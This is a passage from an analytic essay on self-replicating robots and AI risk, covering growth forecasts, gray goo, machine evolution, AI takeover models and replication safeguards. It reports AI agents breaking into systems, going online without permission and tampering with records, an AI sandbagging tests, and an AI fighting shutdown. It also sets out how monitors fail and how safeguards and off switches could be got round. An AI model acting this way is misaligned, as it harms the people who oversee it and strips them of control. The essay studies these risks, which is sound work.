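In many fields, each new discovery takes more research than the last. This does little to weaken Binder's one-year figure, which assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. It is a bigger problem for the forecast that doubling times will fall to weeks, which depends on production becoming steadily cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar concede that if one type of equipment doesn't get cheaper, it could hold back all the others.

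Returns could also fall because people don't want that many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. Commenters on Part 1 suggested that arms races could keep demand growing after that.

A harder problem is work that robots can't do. Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. The formula is the same as for imports, with human work as the vitamin part. Twentyfold growth is just over four doublings. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as its workforce unless someone automates the remaining tasks, which Binder expects to have happened by then.

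Some researchers expect physical work to take much longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks need far more computing power than mental ones. In its example, computers can take over the mental task after 11.5 years but the physical task only after 92. This gap depends heavily on the paper's assumption that computing power grows by about 20 per cent a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. At that rate, the same equation gives about 12 years for the physical task.

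Most economists' forecasts are far lower than Binder's. *Forecasts of AI growth* (2025) includes a forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI helps output nearly double over 20 years. If output doubled every year, it would grow about a millionfold in that time. Most of this gap arises because Baily and colleagues consider AI that makes workers more productive, while Binder considers AI that replaces them.

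Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) takes a position between the two. It treats explosive growth, defined as output more than 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year, as a real possibility, but warns against high confidence because the forecasts apply economic models to conditions in which they have never been tested. Better data on present-day factories would improve these forecasts. *Explosive growth from substitution* identifies the share of human labour in the AI supply chain as the most uncertain number and says that nobody has yet studied it seriously. Measuring that share every year would show whether the industry was getting closer to running without human workers.

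### Regulation

Governments could slow growth by refusing permits for mines, power lines and factories. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that any country that waived its permit rules would soon have most of the world's industry, which would pressure others to do the same. Binder makes a similar argument about the United States and China, and adds that even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting.

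This argument assumes that a country that allows the factories can also equip them. A small country that welcomed robot factories would have to import most of the parts, so its suppliers could hold it to linear growth by limiting exports. Limiting growth in China or the United States this way would be much harder, because each already makes a large share of what it needs.

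## Runaway growth and machine evolution

Forecasts of an industrial explosion assume that somebody wants the growth and reinvests in it. Self-replicating machines might also multiply when nobody wants more of them, because of an accident or a change in their own software, and neither would require a hostile or even a clever AI.

### Gray goo

In the best-known version, from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the machines are the size of molecules. These "assemblers" would build products, including more assemblers, atom by atom. Drexler warned that assemblers able to survive in the open might outcompete living things. Artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days, perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. This scenario became known as gray goo, although the machines need not be gray or gooey. Drexler's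 point was that they could win the competition for resources and still be less inspiring than the life they replaced.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, noted that gray goo would need five abilities in one small device. It would have to move, use some kind of shell to keep out harmful chemicals and light, carry and read its own instructions, digest whatever it found, and build parts from the result. This would be full closure in a machine the size of a very small bacterium. The closest existing device is probably New York University's DNA robot, which doesn't digest anything and relies on researchers to supply its parts.

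### How fast it could eat the living world

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how quickly this could happen. He began by ignoring every limit except the supply of living matter:

1. The smallest machine that could do the job has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes.
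2. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and is 23 per cent carbon. Machines built mainly of carbon could therefore reach a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms.
3. One machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, so reaching that total takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

A laboratory accident could not do this in three hours, because the machines would have to travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. Someone would have to release them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites to cut that to six hours. They could also run short of sulphur, because Drexler's designs use far more of it than living things contain. Waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

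Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. By his estimate, the last doubling alone gives off E ≈ 5 × 10²³ joules, which the Earth has to radiate into space. To keep the surface no hotter than a temperature T, the last doubling must take at least:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

R is the Earth's radius and S is the sunlight that warms the surface, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ links temperature to radiation, and ε is how well the surface radiates, which Freitas set at 0.97. In this simple model, the planet settles at 281 kelvin (8°C) without replicators. At 285 kelvin it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun, so the last doubling takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months. Finishing the whole job in three hours would release more than 250 times as much heat as sunlight delivers, which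 would burn the machines' food before they could consume it.

Freitas concluded that satellites could spot fast replicators by their heat in time for people to stop them. Slower ones could hide their heat but would take many years, and plants would grow back in the meantime. He estimated that the machines would have to destroy 0.4 to 10 per cent of all living matter every year to outpace this regrowth.

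Peter McCluskey objected that the machines wouldn't have to convert everything they kill. They could chop up most living matter and eat only what they need to travel and copy themselves, which would presumably release much less heat. This seems right, because Freitas's E is the energy needed to build replicators, and killing a plant takes far less.

Freitas's own figures for airborne replicators are also less reassuring than his conclusion. Machines made from the gases in air and powered by sunlight could block 1 per cent of the light after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. That leaves about three and a half hours to respond. Sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines earlier, but his main remedy is a fleet of net-carrying nanorobots, which are also hypothetical and would have to be built and stationed around the world in advance.

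Freitas's argument about accidents is more convincing. A machine that can consume every kind of living thing would require a long, deliberate design effort, or experiments that set out to create general-purpose artificial life. He thought the greatest near-term risk was a simpler replicator that consumed one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or road asphalt.

### Factories instead of free-living machines

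In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold its molecular tools in fixed positions, pass parts along conveyor belts and make products in bulk, all without being able to move about or feed on natural materials. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called this approach simpler and more efficient, and complained that talk of gray goo had drawn attention away from more serious issues.

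By this argument, nobody has a commercial reason to build gray goo, which makes an accident less likely but would not stop someone who wanted a weapon. More than twenty years later, nobody has built either a free-living assembler or the desktop factory.

### What applies to large robots

Large robots can't get both materials and energy from the same source, which is gray goo's most dangerous ability. A forest contains plenty of carbon but no steel, magnets or chips, and rock contains metals but hardly any energy. Freitas calculated that natural radioactivity in ordinary rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while nanorobots need at least 100,000 watts. A factory that gets its materials from rock therefore needs a separate source of power.

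That power supply is a weak point. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the chapter on replication from NASA's 1980 study, points out that every cell in an organism produces its own energy, but a factory generates power centrally and distributes it. Cutting the main supply would stop the whole factory.

Large machines are also slow and easy to see. If someone built NASA's seed factory, 120 metres across, on Earth and the number of factories doubled every year, they would cover less than 12 square kilometres after ten years. After 20 years they would cover about 12,000, roughly the area of Qatar. They would need nearly 14 more years to cover all the world's land, and they would cover half of it in the last year. This part of the gray goo argument does apply to large machines, since a problem can stay small for decades and then become unmanageable within a few doublings.

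The NASA team worried more about replicators weighing roughly 100 kilograms to 10 tonnes, because a large population of them might be almost impossible to control. A typical humanoid robot falls just below that range. The team suggested "predator" machines that would take replicators apart. According to Freitas, holding the population steady requires at least d/τ defenders per replicator, where d is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator and τ is the time a replicator needs to copy itself. If d is an hour and τ is a month, one defender can hold back about 720 replicators. With the same d, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds would require 36 defenders each.

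Heat would eventually matter for large machines too. By Freitas's formula, energy use 100 times today's would warm the Earth directly by about 0.8°C if the energy came from nuclear power. Solar power would add much less, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

No existing robot could start runaway growth. Columbia's robots stop reproducing when they run out of modules, and Tesla's line in Fremont stops if suppliers stop delivering parts or employees stop working.

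### How machines could evolve

Imperfect copying creates a different problem, because the machines could evolve. A population evolves by natural selection, without anyone intending it, if its members vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and some variations lead to more surviving offspring than others.

*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* gives the example of a machine that starts to reproduce at the expense of its other tasks and passes this trait on. If ordinary machines each make one copy of themselves a year and spend the rest of their time on useful products, their number doubles every year. The number of changed machines, which make two copies a year and no products, triples. If one machine in 1,000 changes, its descendants will outnumber all the others after about 17 years. With 100-second generations, this would take about half an hour.

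The NASA team imagined that machines that repaired their own kind and dismantled others would become more common. Some machines might then imitate the signs of kinship to get repairs from other kinds, and others might become better at detecting the imitation.

Something similar has happened in software. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a system in which small programs compete for memory and processor time. *More Recent Developments* recounts that faster programs evolved, along with short parasites that could not reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Ray had deliberately made the copying imperfect, whereas the designer of a self-replicating factory can design against copying errors.

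### Why digital blueprints rarely mutate

A machine can copy a digital blueprint almost perfectly. If a copier got one bit in a trillion wrong, about 24 per cent of copies of the NASA factory's 272-billion-bit memory would contain at least one error. The machine could catch these errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If the copy's checksum doesn't match the original's, the machine copies the file again.

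A faulty file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching a 32-bit checksum by chance, so only about one copy in 18 billion would contain an undetected error. A longer checksum would make such errors even rarer. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes using error-detecting and error-correcting codes to prevent self-replicating machines from evolving.

Any error that got through would probably be useless. Most random changes to the drawing of a motor produce a worse motor or none at all, and evolution needs some changes that leave a working design. Freitas and Merkle cite AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that designers check whether any likely mutation leads to another working design.

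They also describe a gap in this protection, because machines may pass on information that isn't in their instructions. For example, if a robot measured parts against its own forearm, and that forearm was slightly too long, its offspring would have the same fault even though the checksum still matched.

The physical replicators built so far pose almost no risk of evolving. Taylor and Dorin note that these machines reproduce too slowly and need surroundings that are too specialised. Natural selection usually works over many generations, and Columbia's newest robots have not yet produced a second generation.

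### Software that rewrites itself

Checksums protect a file from accidental changes but not deliberate ones. If a robot's software rewrites itself and then calculates a new checksum, the robot's offspring will inherit the new version perfectly. Self-modification can therefore restore the variation that error correction removes.

Designers may have good reasons to let self-replicating machines reprogram themselves. NASA's lunar factory was meant to run with little or no help in conditions that nobody could fully predict. According to *Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings "probably must also be capable of a certain amount of automatic or self-reprogramming". It might then alter the rules of behaviour its designers gave it. Putting those rules in permanent hardware might not prevent this, because a machine that can repair itself may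 also be able to rewire itself.

The team concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities to get around its off switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing programs and rebuilding its hardware. Today's AI models write programs well, but robots still can't rebuild their own circuits. For now, that makes a hardware off switch harder to defeat than a software rule.

Machines could also inherit what their parents learn. *The Next Evolution* describes a parent that, after a lifetime of learning, copies the state of its control system into its offspring. For a robot controlled by a neural network, this would mean copying the network's parameters, or weights. *To evolve or not to evolve* proposes keeping the weights fixed, which would also stop the machine from learning while it works.

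Robot companies mostly train their models centrally and then install the same version on many robots. Natural selection cannot act on identical software, and the robots don't build their own successors. Evolution would become a real possibility if each robot learned separately and passed its own version of the model to the robots it built. Xie's *Dalek* design already does something like this in software.

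### Machines as an invasive species

Taylor and Dorin compare evolving replicators to invasive species, but warn that the machines could do far more damage. Unlike an invasive plant or animal, they would not share their basic biochemistry with the life around them, and they might form a parallel ecosystem that deprived ours of matter, energy and space. Taylor and Dorin think even very simple evolving replicators might threaten human survival.

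But the lack of shared biochemistry also puts machines at a disadvantage. Australia's cane toads descend from about a hundred animals brought to Queensland in 1935, which found plenty to eat there. A humanoid robot released in the same place would have no predators, but it would find no motors, chips or charging points. The comparison with invasive species therefore suits gray goo much better than today's robots. Taylor and Dorin themselves consider large evolving machines the least likely kind of replicator to appear soon.

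### Waste, depletion and unwanted copies

Self-replicating factories could do a lot of damage even while working as designed. In a 1972 lecture quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Freeman Dyson predicted that people would always control such machines, but warned that unwise use would offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

Waste would grow along with the machines. Making 1,000 copies of NASA's lunar factory would leave nearly 4 million tonnes of processed soil. Worn-out machines would add to this, and Taylor and Dorin note that several writers have warned of dead parts clogging the environment unless the machines recycle them. Humanoid robots add very little waste today. If each weighs 60 kilograms, those shipped in the first nine months of 2026 weigh about 2,300 tonnes, compared with the 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment that the United Nations estimated the world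 discarded in 2022.

In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story about depletion, "Autofac", a network of automated factories keeps running after a war because nobody can tell it that the war is over. Each factory has a fixed territory, but the network as a whole has no limit and has already used up half a dozen basic minerals. A real industry could run short of a mineral, such as the copper needed for the solar power that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, even without such a breakdown in communication.

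When growth is exponential, stopping one generation late also leaves twice as many machines as intended. A company that wants 1,024 factories needs ten doublings from the first one, and if the order to stop arrives one generation late, it has 2,048. A small misjudgement can also produce too many copies, as it did with the computer worm that graduate student Robert Morris released in November 1988. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but even if the answer was yes, it installed another about one time in seven in case the answer was false. Copies piled up until many computers became unusable.

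Unlike the worm, physical replicators are limited by cost, because every copy uses parts, energy and space that someone has to pay for. That limit would weaken as closure rose and costs fell, but it is still strong. Building an Optimus that nobody ordered would use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of parts, and Tesla would probably notice that they were missing.

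## What an AI could do with robots that reproduce

An AI that ordered robots for purposes of its own would face the same obstacle, because people buy the parts, run the power stations and mend the machines. The main argument that AI-controlled replication is dangerous starts from this dependence:

1. AI systems need people for electricity, chips, repairs and building work.
2. While they do, people can stop them, and an AI that destroyed human society would also destroy itself.
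3. Robots that could reproduce the whole industry behind AI would end this need.
4. An AI whose aims conflicted with ours could then gain by taking control.

An AI's aims, in this argument, are whatever its behaviour reliably works towards. It doesn't have to be conscious or bear anyone ill will.

### How well dependence protects people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that an AI would not survive killing everyone today, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, came to a similar view after studying how AI might cause human extinction. In Scientific American in May 2025, he listed four things an AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, control of dangerous physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and a way to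 keep operating without people afterwards.

Nobody knows how many people today's AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra guesses tens of millions. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. Forty million people would be about half a per cent of humanity. An AI that depends on them has a reason to keep power engineers and chip technicians alive, along with whoever feeds and houses them, but not necessarily everyone else. Cotra notes that if the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might need only people it had coerced or won over.

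People can also become less able to stop an AI while it still needs them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but no workable way to manage without it. A hospital that had let its manual procedures lapse would be in this position. Backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work make switching off less disruptive.

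Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the argument into a bargaining model in which people and AI divide a stock of resources. Let x be the share people need to live as well as they did before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, so that θ is 0 for complete dependence and 1 for complete independence. Let γ be the damage people could do if relations broke down, again as a fraction of the AI's full output. An AI that cares only about its own output will agree to leave people their share only if:

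x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them and x is 0.2. If people can do no damage, leaving them that fifth benefits an AI that would lose 30 per cent of its output without them, but not one that would lose only 10 per cent. Once robots have raised θ to 1, the AI no longer needs people to maintain its output, and it would benefit from leaving them a fifth of the resources only if they could destroy more than a fifth of that output.

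Meeting this condition lets people get a good deal from the AI but doesn't guarantee it. An AI with enough bargaining power would pay people only what it took to keep them working. If several identical groups could supply what the AI needed, they would undercut each other until none gained from the deal, even if the AI badly needed the supply. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. A chip company might have that leverage even if most of the public did not.

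### When AI could do without people

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. This requires all four kinds of closure, for data centres and chip plants as well as robots. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

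Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is controlling them, which AI is quickly getting better at. Lee also doubts that their bodies are good enough, because of the same problems with hands and wear that Tesla faces. He expects companies to find it cheaper to use specialised machines for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest. That person may have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

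Lee and Cotra also disagree about chip plants. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, is in those workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

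The robots of 2026 better support Lee's view. The furniture-building model needed hundreds of demonstrations for each product, so it was far from being able to work out an unfamiliar machine alone. There are also too few robots. In the third quarter of 2026, companies shipped humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every year and no robot wore out, shipping 33 million would take nine years. Fewer might be enough, since a robot can work day and night, but they would need good hands long before the end of the decade. Cotra's ten years is possible if AI solves the hand and repair problems early, and optimistic otherwise.

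AI would also become independent of people gradually. In a later article in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep a sector going without people. At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

Mohseni's θ is barely above zero at adequacy, so an AI that killed everyone at that point could survive but would lose nearly all its output. A self-sufficient AI could therefore still have a strong reason to keep people alive. A very patient AI, or one that expected people to shut it down, might accept the loss.

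### Why an independent AI might take control

Independence gives an AI the opportunity to take control, but the AI also needs a motive. The motive usually proposed is an open-ended goal, such as running as much computation as possible, because any land, energy or metal that people use could go toward that goal instead. Mohseni assumes such "insatiable" goals and doesn't try to prove that AI systems will have them.

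If they do, a little goodwill towards people isn't enough. Let α be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a fully independent AI gives to human welfare as opposed to its own goal. For people to end up better off than before AI, α must be at least:

κx / (κx + b)

Here b is people's welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units, and κ is how much the AI can produce with one unit of resources. With x at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. These figures depend on the choice of units, but the minimum rises with κ in any units, because an AI that can produce more with the resources gives up more by leaving some to people.

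Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, as an AI with a modest goal might. But an AI could leave people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Farmers weren't hostile to horses and mules, but the United States still lost most of both after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

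Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, suggests that an ambitious AI might prefer to leave. It could cooperate with people while it needed their factories, and gradually build its own industry on Mars or elsewhere. Potapov starts from a model in which people shut the AI down with probability p at each step, unless it pays a one-off cost C to fight them and remove that risk. If the AI earns a reward r at each step and values each step at a fraction d of the one before, fighting gains it:

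r / (1 − d) − r / (1 − d(1 − p)) − C

With a discount factor d of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, an AI gains by fighting shutdown if it would lose less than about 50 steps' reward by doing so. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, that threshold drops to nine steps' reward. An AI that becomes harder to switch off therefore has less reason to fight shutdown. In the meantime, starting a fight would cut it off from the components it still needed.

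This is a good reason to expect cooperation early on, and the early period could be long. Potapov thinks an independent industry in space would take several decades to a century, even with much better robots. But the formula counts only one motive, the risk of shutdown. An AI with an insatiable goal would still have a use for the Earth, and fighting would cost it less once it had factories that people couldn't reach. Potapov doesn't claim that the space option makes alignment unnecessary. (Alignment means giving an AI aims that match human ones.)

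### Whether AI controllers stay within bounds

A well-aligned AI would have no reason to take control, however many robots it had. But it is hard to know whether an AI is well aligned, and the evidence from 2026 gives reason for concern. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests after a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

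These agents were trying to complete the tests they had been set, not to take over anything, but they ignored limits that got in the way. That is worrying enough for a robot factory, because a controller with a production target might likewise ignore a cap on the number of robots or a rule about who approves purchases.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited abilities will offer less protection as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but were getting better at working autonomously and at distinguishing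 tests from real use.

Even if most controllers were well aligned, misaligned ones could crowd them out. In Mohseni's model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so one that leaves nothing for people grows faster than one that leaves them a fifth. Monitoring can reverse this. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate 60 per cent of the resources of those they catch, misaligned variants lose 30 per cent on average. That is more than the fifth that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned ones die out.

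But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned variants as those variants spread among the monitors. With these numbers, the misaligned variants take over once they make up more than a third of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Scenarios with a robot economy

The best-known account of how AI might use a robot industry to take control is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. In the version where companies and governments keep racing, events go as follows:

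1. By the end of 2027, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 has become a trusted adviser to the US government.
2. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.
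3. Each country's AI warns its military about the other's weapons, and commanders accept taking people out of the loop.
4. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty. Both governments replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, which secretly serves the AIs' own aims.
5. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of room. The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

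In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI gains political influence first and robots second, and attacks only when it no longer needs people. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that by then the AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without us.

The robot build-up is probably the least plausible part of the timetable. A million robots a month is nearly 190 times the rate at which companies shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, output would have to double about every four months. The comparison is rough, because the scenario doesn't say how many of its robots are humanoids. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Kokotajlo answers that car factories could switch to making robots, as factories switched to weapons in wartime. That could raise output quickly, but only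 after somebody had designed a robot worth making in such numbers.

The authors didn't all expect events to move this fast, and their median dates for the arrival of very powerful AI ranged from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one of Kokotajlo's estimates forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, but it concerned AI that writes software, not robotics. A ten-year delay in robotics would change the scenario's dates much more than its logic.

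People could also lose control without an attack. In one story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons and join the workforce in 2030. They soon do almost all paid work, and industries where robots serve robots come to dominate the stock market. People become a minority of consumers and voters, with little political power. This could happen only if robots could do nearly every job and governments granted them legal personhood, which governments could refuse to do.

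### Working through people, visible factories and rival fleets

An AI might not need robots to take control. In AI 2027, the AI uses human builders first, and people are still more capable than any general-purpose robot. Lee thinks an AI could use cameras and earpieces to run a whole society of people a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra also thinks an AI might take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work. She says companies shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards.

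This objection is right that an AI wouldn't need replicating robots to take over, but they would make a takeover much harder to reverse. People under an AI's control could still strike, sabotage the power supply or change their minds. A robot workforce that could replace itself would remove that risk to the AI and let it survive human extinction.

A large build-up would be easy to see, and satellite pictures could show how many robot factories there are, but people couldn't tell from this what the AI in charge of them would do later. AI 2027 describes factories that are public, profitable and popular with investors, and the people who warn about them have been wrong before.

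An AI could also hide how capable it was. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI may gain by underperforming in tests, provided it values continuing to run and is unlikely to be caught. An AI that deliberately did assembly jobs badly could keep its supervisors from worrying while they installed more robots.

Competition between owners might offer better protection, because an AI that controlled one company's robots would face the robots of all the others. But Kokotajlo argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that covers AI risk, that there may be few truly separate controllers. If one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three leading models, he says, about ten "minds" make almost all the decisions. In AI 2027, two such minds decide that a deal is better than a fight.

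That deal depends on the AIs designing a successor that both can trust, which is impossible today, according to the scenario. Until they can, rival AIs would have much the same trouble trusting each other as rival governments do. Separate fleets therefore seem to offer real protection, as long as they run different models and have different owners.

### Rulers who no longer need workers and soldiers

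A government, company or small group could use obedient robots to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists human takeover as a separate challenge from AI takeover. Good alignment doesn't solve it, because a robot that faithfully carries out its owner's wishes would also obey an owner who wants to become a dictator.

Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to fight, work and administer for them, and those people sometimes refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose support someone needs to seize or keep power. Workers would lose leverage too, since a general strike would have little effect on a country whose factories run without them.

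*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI agents as a way of turning capital into labour. A state's strength would then depend less on its population and more on how many AI chips it had. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that AI surveillance could support a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. Alexander expects a milder form of the problem even if alignment succeeds. He thinks power would by default go to a few dozen technology owners and US officials, who would be too divided to rule as outright dictators.

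Mohseni's model covers this case if the second party is the people who control the AI, rather than the AI itself, and α is how much those people care about everyone else.

This danger could arrive well before an AI takeover, because it requires far less closure. A ruler with a robot police force could keep importing chips and paying foreign technicians, and would only have to replace the people at home who might refuse orders. Foreign suppliers could still restrain the ruler by cutting off parts.

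Military competition could push governments to adopt robot forces before they had good safeguards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how races in general create pressure to deploy AI before it has been tested adequately. Replication would increase that pressure, because a delay leaves a country further behind when production is growing exponentially. Suppose two countries start with equal robot fleets that double every year, and one stops production for six months of safety tests. It ends up with 71 per cent as many robots as its rival. If the fleets double every three months, the same delay leaves it with 25 per cent.

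The country that falls behind might also attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to consider sabotaging a rival's data centres if they believe their country would otherwise be permanently weaker. If every country then fully automated its forces, rulers and AI could both misuse the same armies. Cotra argues that AI systems that ran every army and outperformed people at every physical job could easily take over if they wanted to.

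### What roboticists think

People who build self-replicating robots are much less worried, mainly because they know how little the robots can do. Amira Abdel-Rahman, who helped develop MIT's self-soldering robot, says in *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* (Science News Explores) that her machines are unlikely to rise up because they follow programmed steps and have no AI. Hod Lipson adds that runaway replication isn't an issue while people have to make the parts. Both reasons hold for today's laboratory robots, but the first will no longer apply once someone connects a modern AI model to one.

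Lipson accepts that robots might one day make their own parts and no longer need people. He thinks designers would then have to ensure that the robots' values matched ours, perhaps by showing them many examples of ethical behaviour, as parents do with children. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who studies robot and AI ethics, thinks any such guidance would be limited, because the real world will always produce situations that nobody prepared for. Even so, he says the thought of self-replicating robots taking over "doesn't keep me up at night", and he doubts it will happen any time soon.

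Lipson worries mainly about the robots' welfare. He told the Financial Times that he imagines a future "kingdom of machines", with thousands of types and a billion of each, and asks who would look after them. "Imagine creating a billion people but not creating the hospitals," he said. His answer is robots that maintain themselves. Such robots would also take over one of the main jobs for which AI still needs people.

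Much of the disagreement between roboticists and AI forecasters is about timing. Jenkins is talking about the near future, while Cotra is asking what happens if AI removes the obstacles that roboticists see every day. RAND takes a position between them. It warns that millions of ordinary robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, a danger even if none could build another. But it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices for computer-controlled machinery could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly.

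## Safeguards in design and law

Engineers had proposed most of the design limits on self-replicating machines by about 2000. They designed them for molecular machines, which nobody has built, but the same ideas apply to robots of any size because most of the limits deny a machine something it needs to reproduce, such as instructions or parts. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, collected many of these limits in its guidelines.

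These limits were mainly meant to guard against accidents, such as a counter sticking and letting the machine keep building copies. An AI controller that can change the machine's design, order its parts and send its commands is harder to guard against because it may control some of the safeguards.

| Limit | How it works | What an AI controller would need to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast architecture | Machines hold no full plan and stop when the commands stop | Control of the transmitter |
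| Encrypted blueprint | A copying error makes the plan unreadable | The key |
| Termination date or generation counter | The machine, or its whole line, stops at a set point | Access to the software, or a design without the limit |
| Audit trail | People can count the copies and step in | A way to falsify or withhold the records |
| Closed site | Machines and materials stay inside | A network connection, or a person willing to help |
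| Vitamin parts | Every copy needs something from outside | A stockpile, another supplier, or a design without the part |

### Broadcasting the instructions

In a broadcast architecture, a central computer sends simple commands to many machines, which carry them out without storing the plan. In von Neumann's terms, the operator keeps the tape and only the constructor multiplies. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

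A machine that breaks down or escapes can do nothing by itself. A fault in the central computer is more serious, because every machine receives the same wrong command. Freitas and Merkle still consider a single source of control safer, and they think this is clearest when the central computer is large and people control it directly.

That last condition no longer holds if an AI runs the central computer. Robots that get their movement commands from a model in a data centre already work much like this. The AI would command every machine at once, but people could also stop them all by cutting one transmission, if they could reach the switch without going through the AI.

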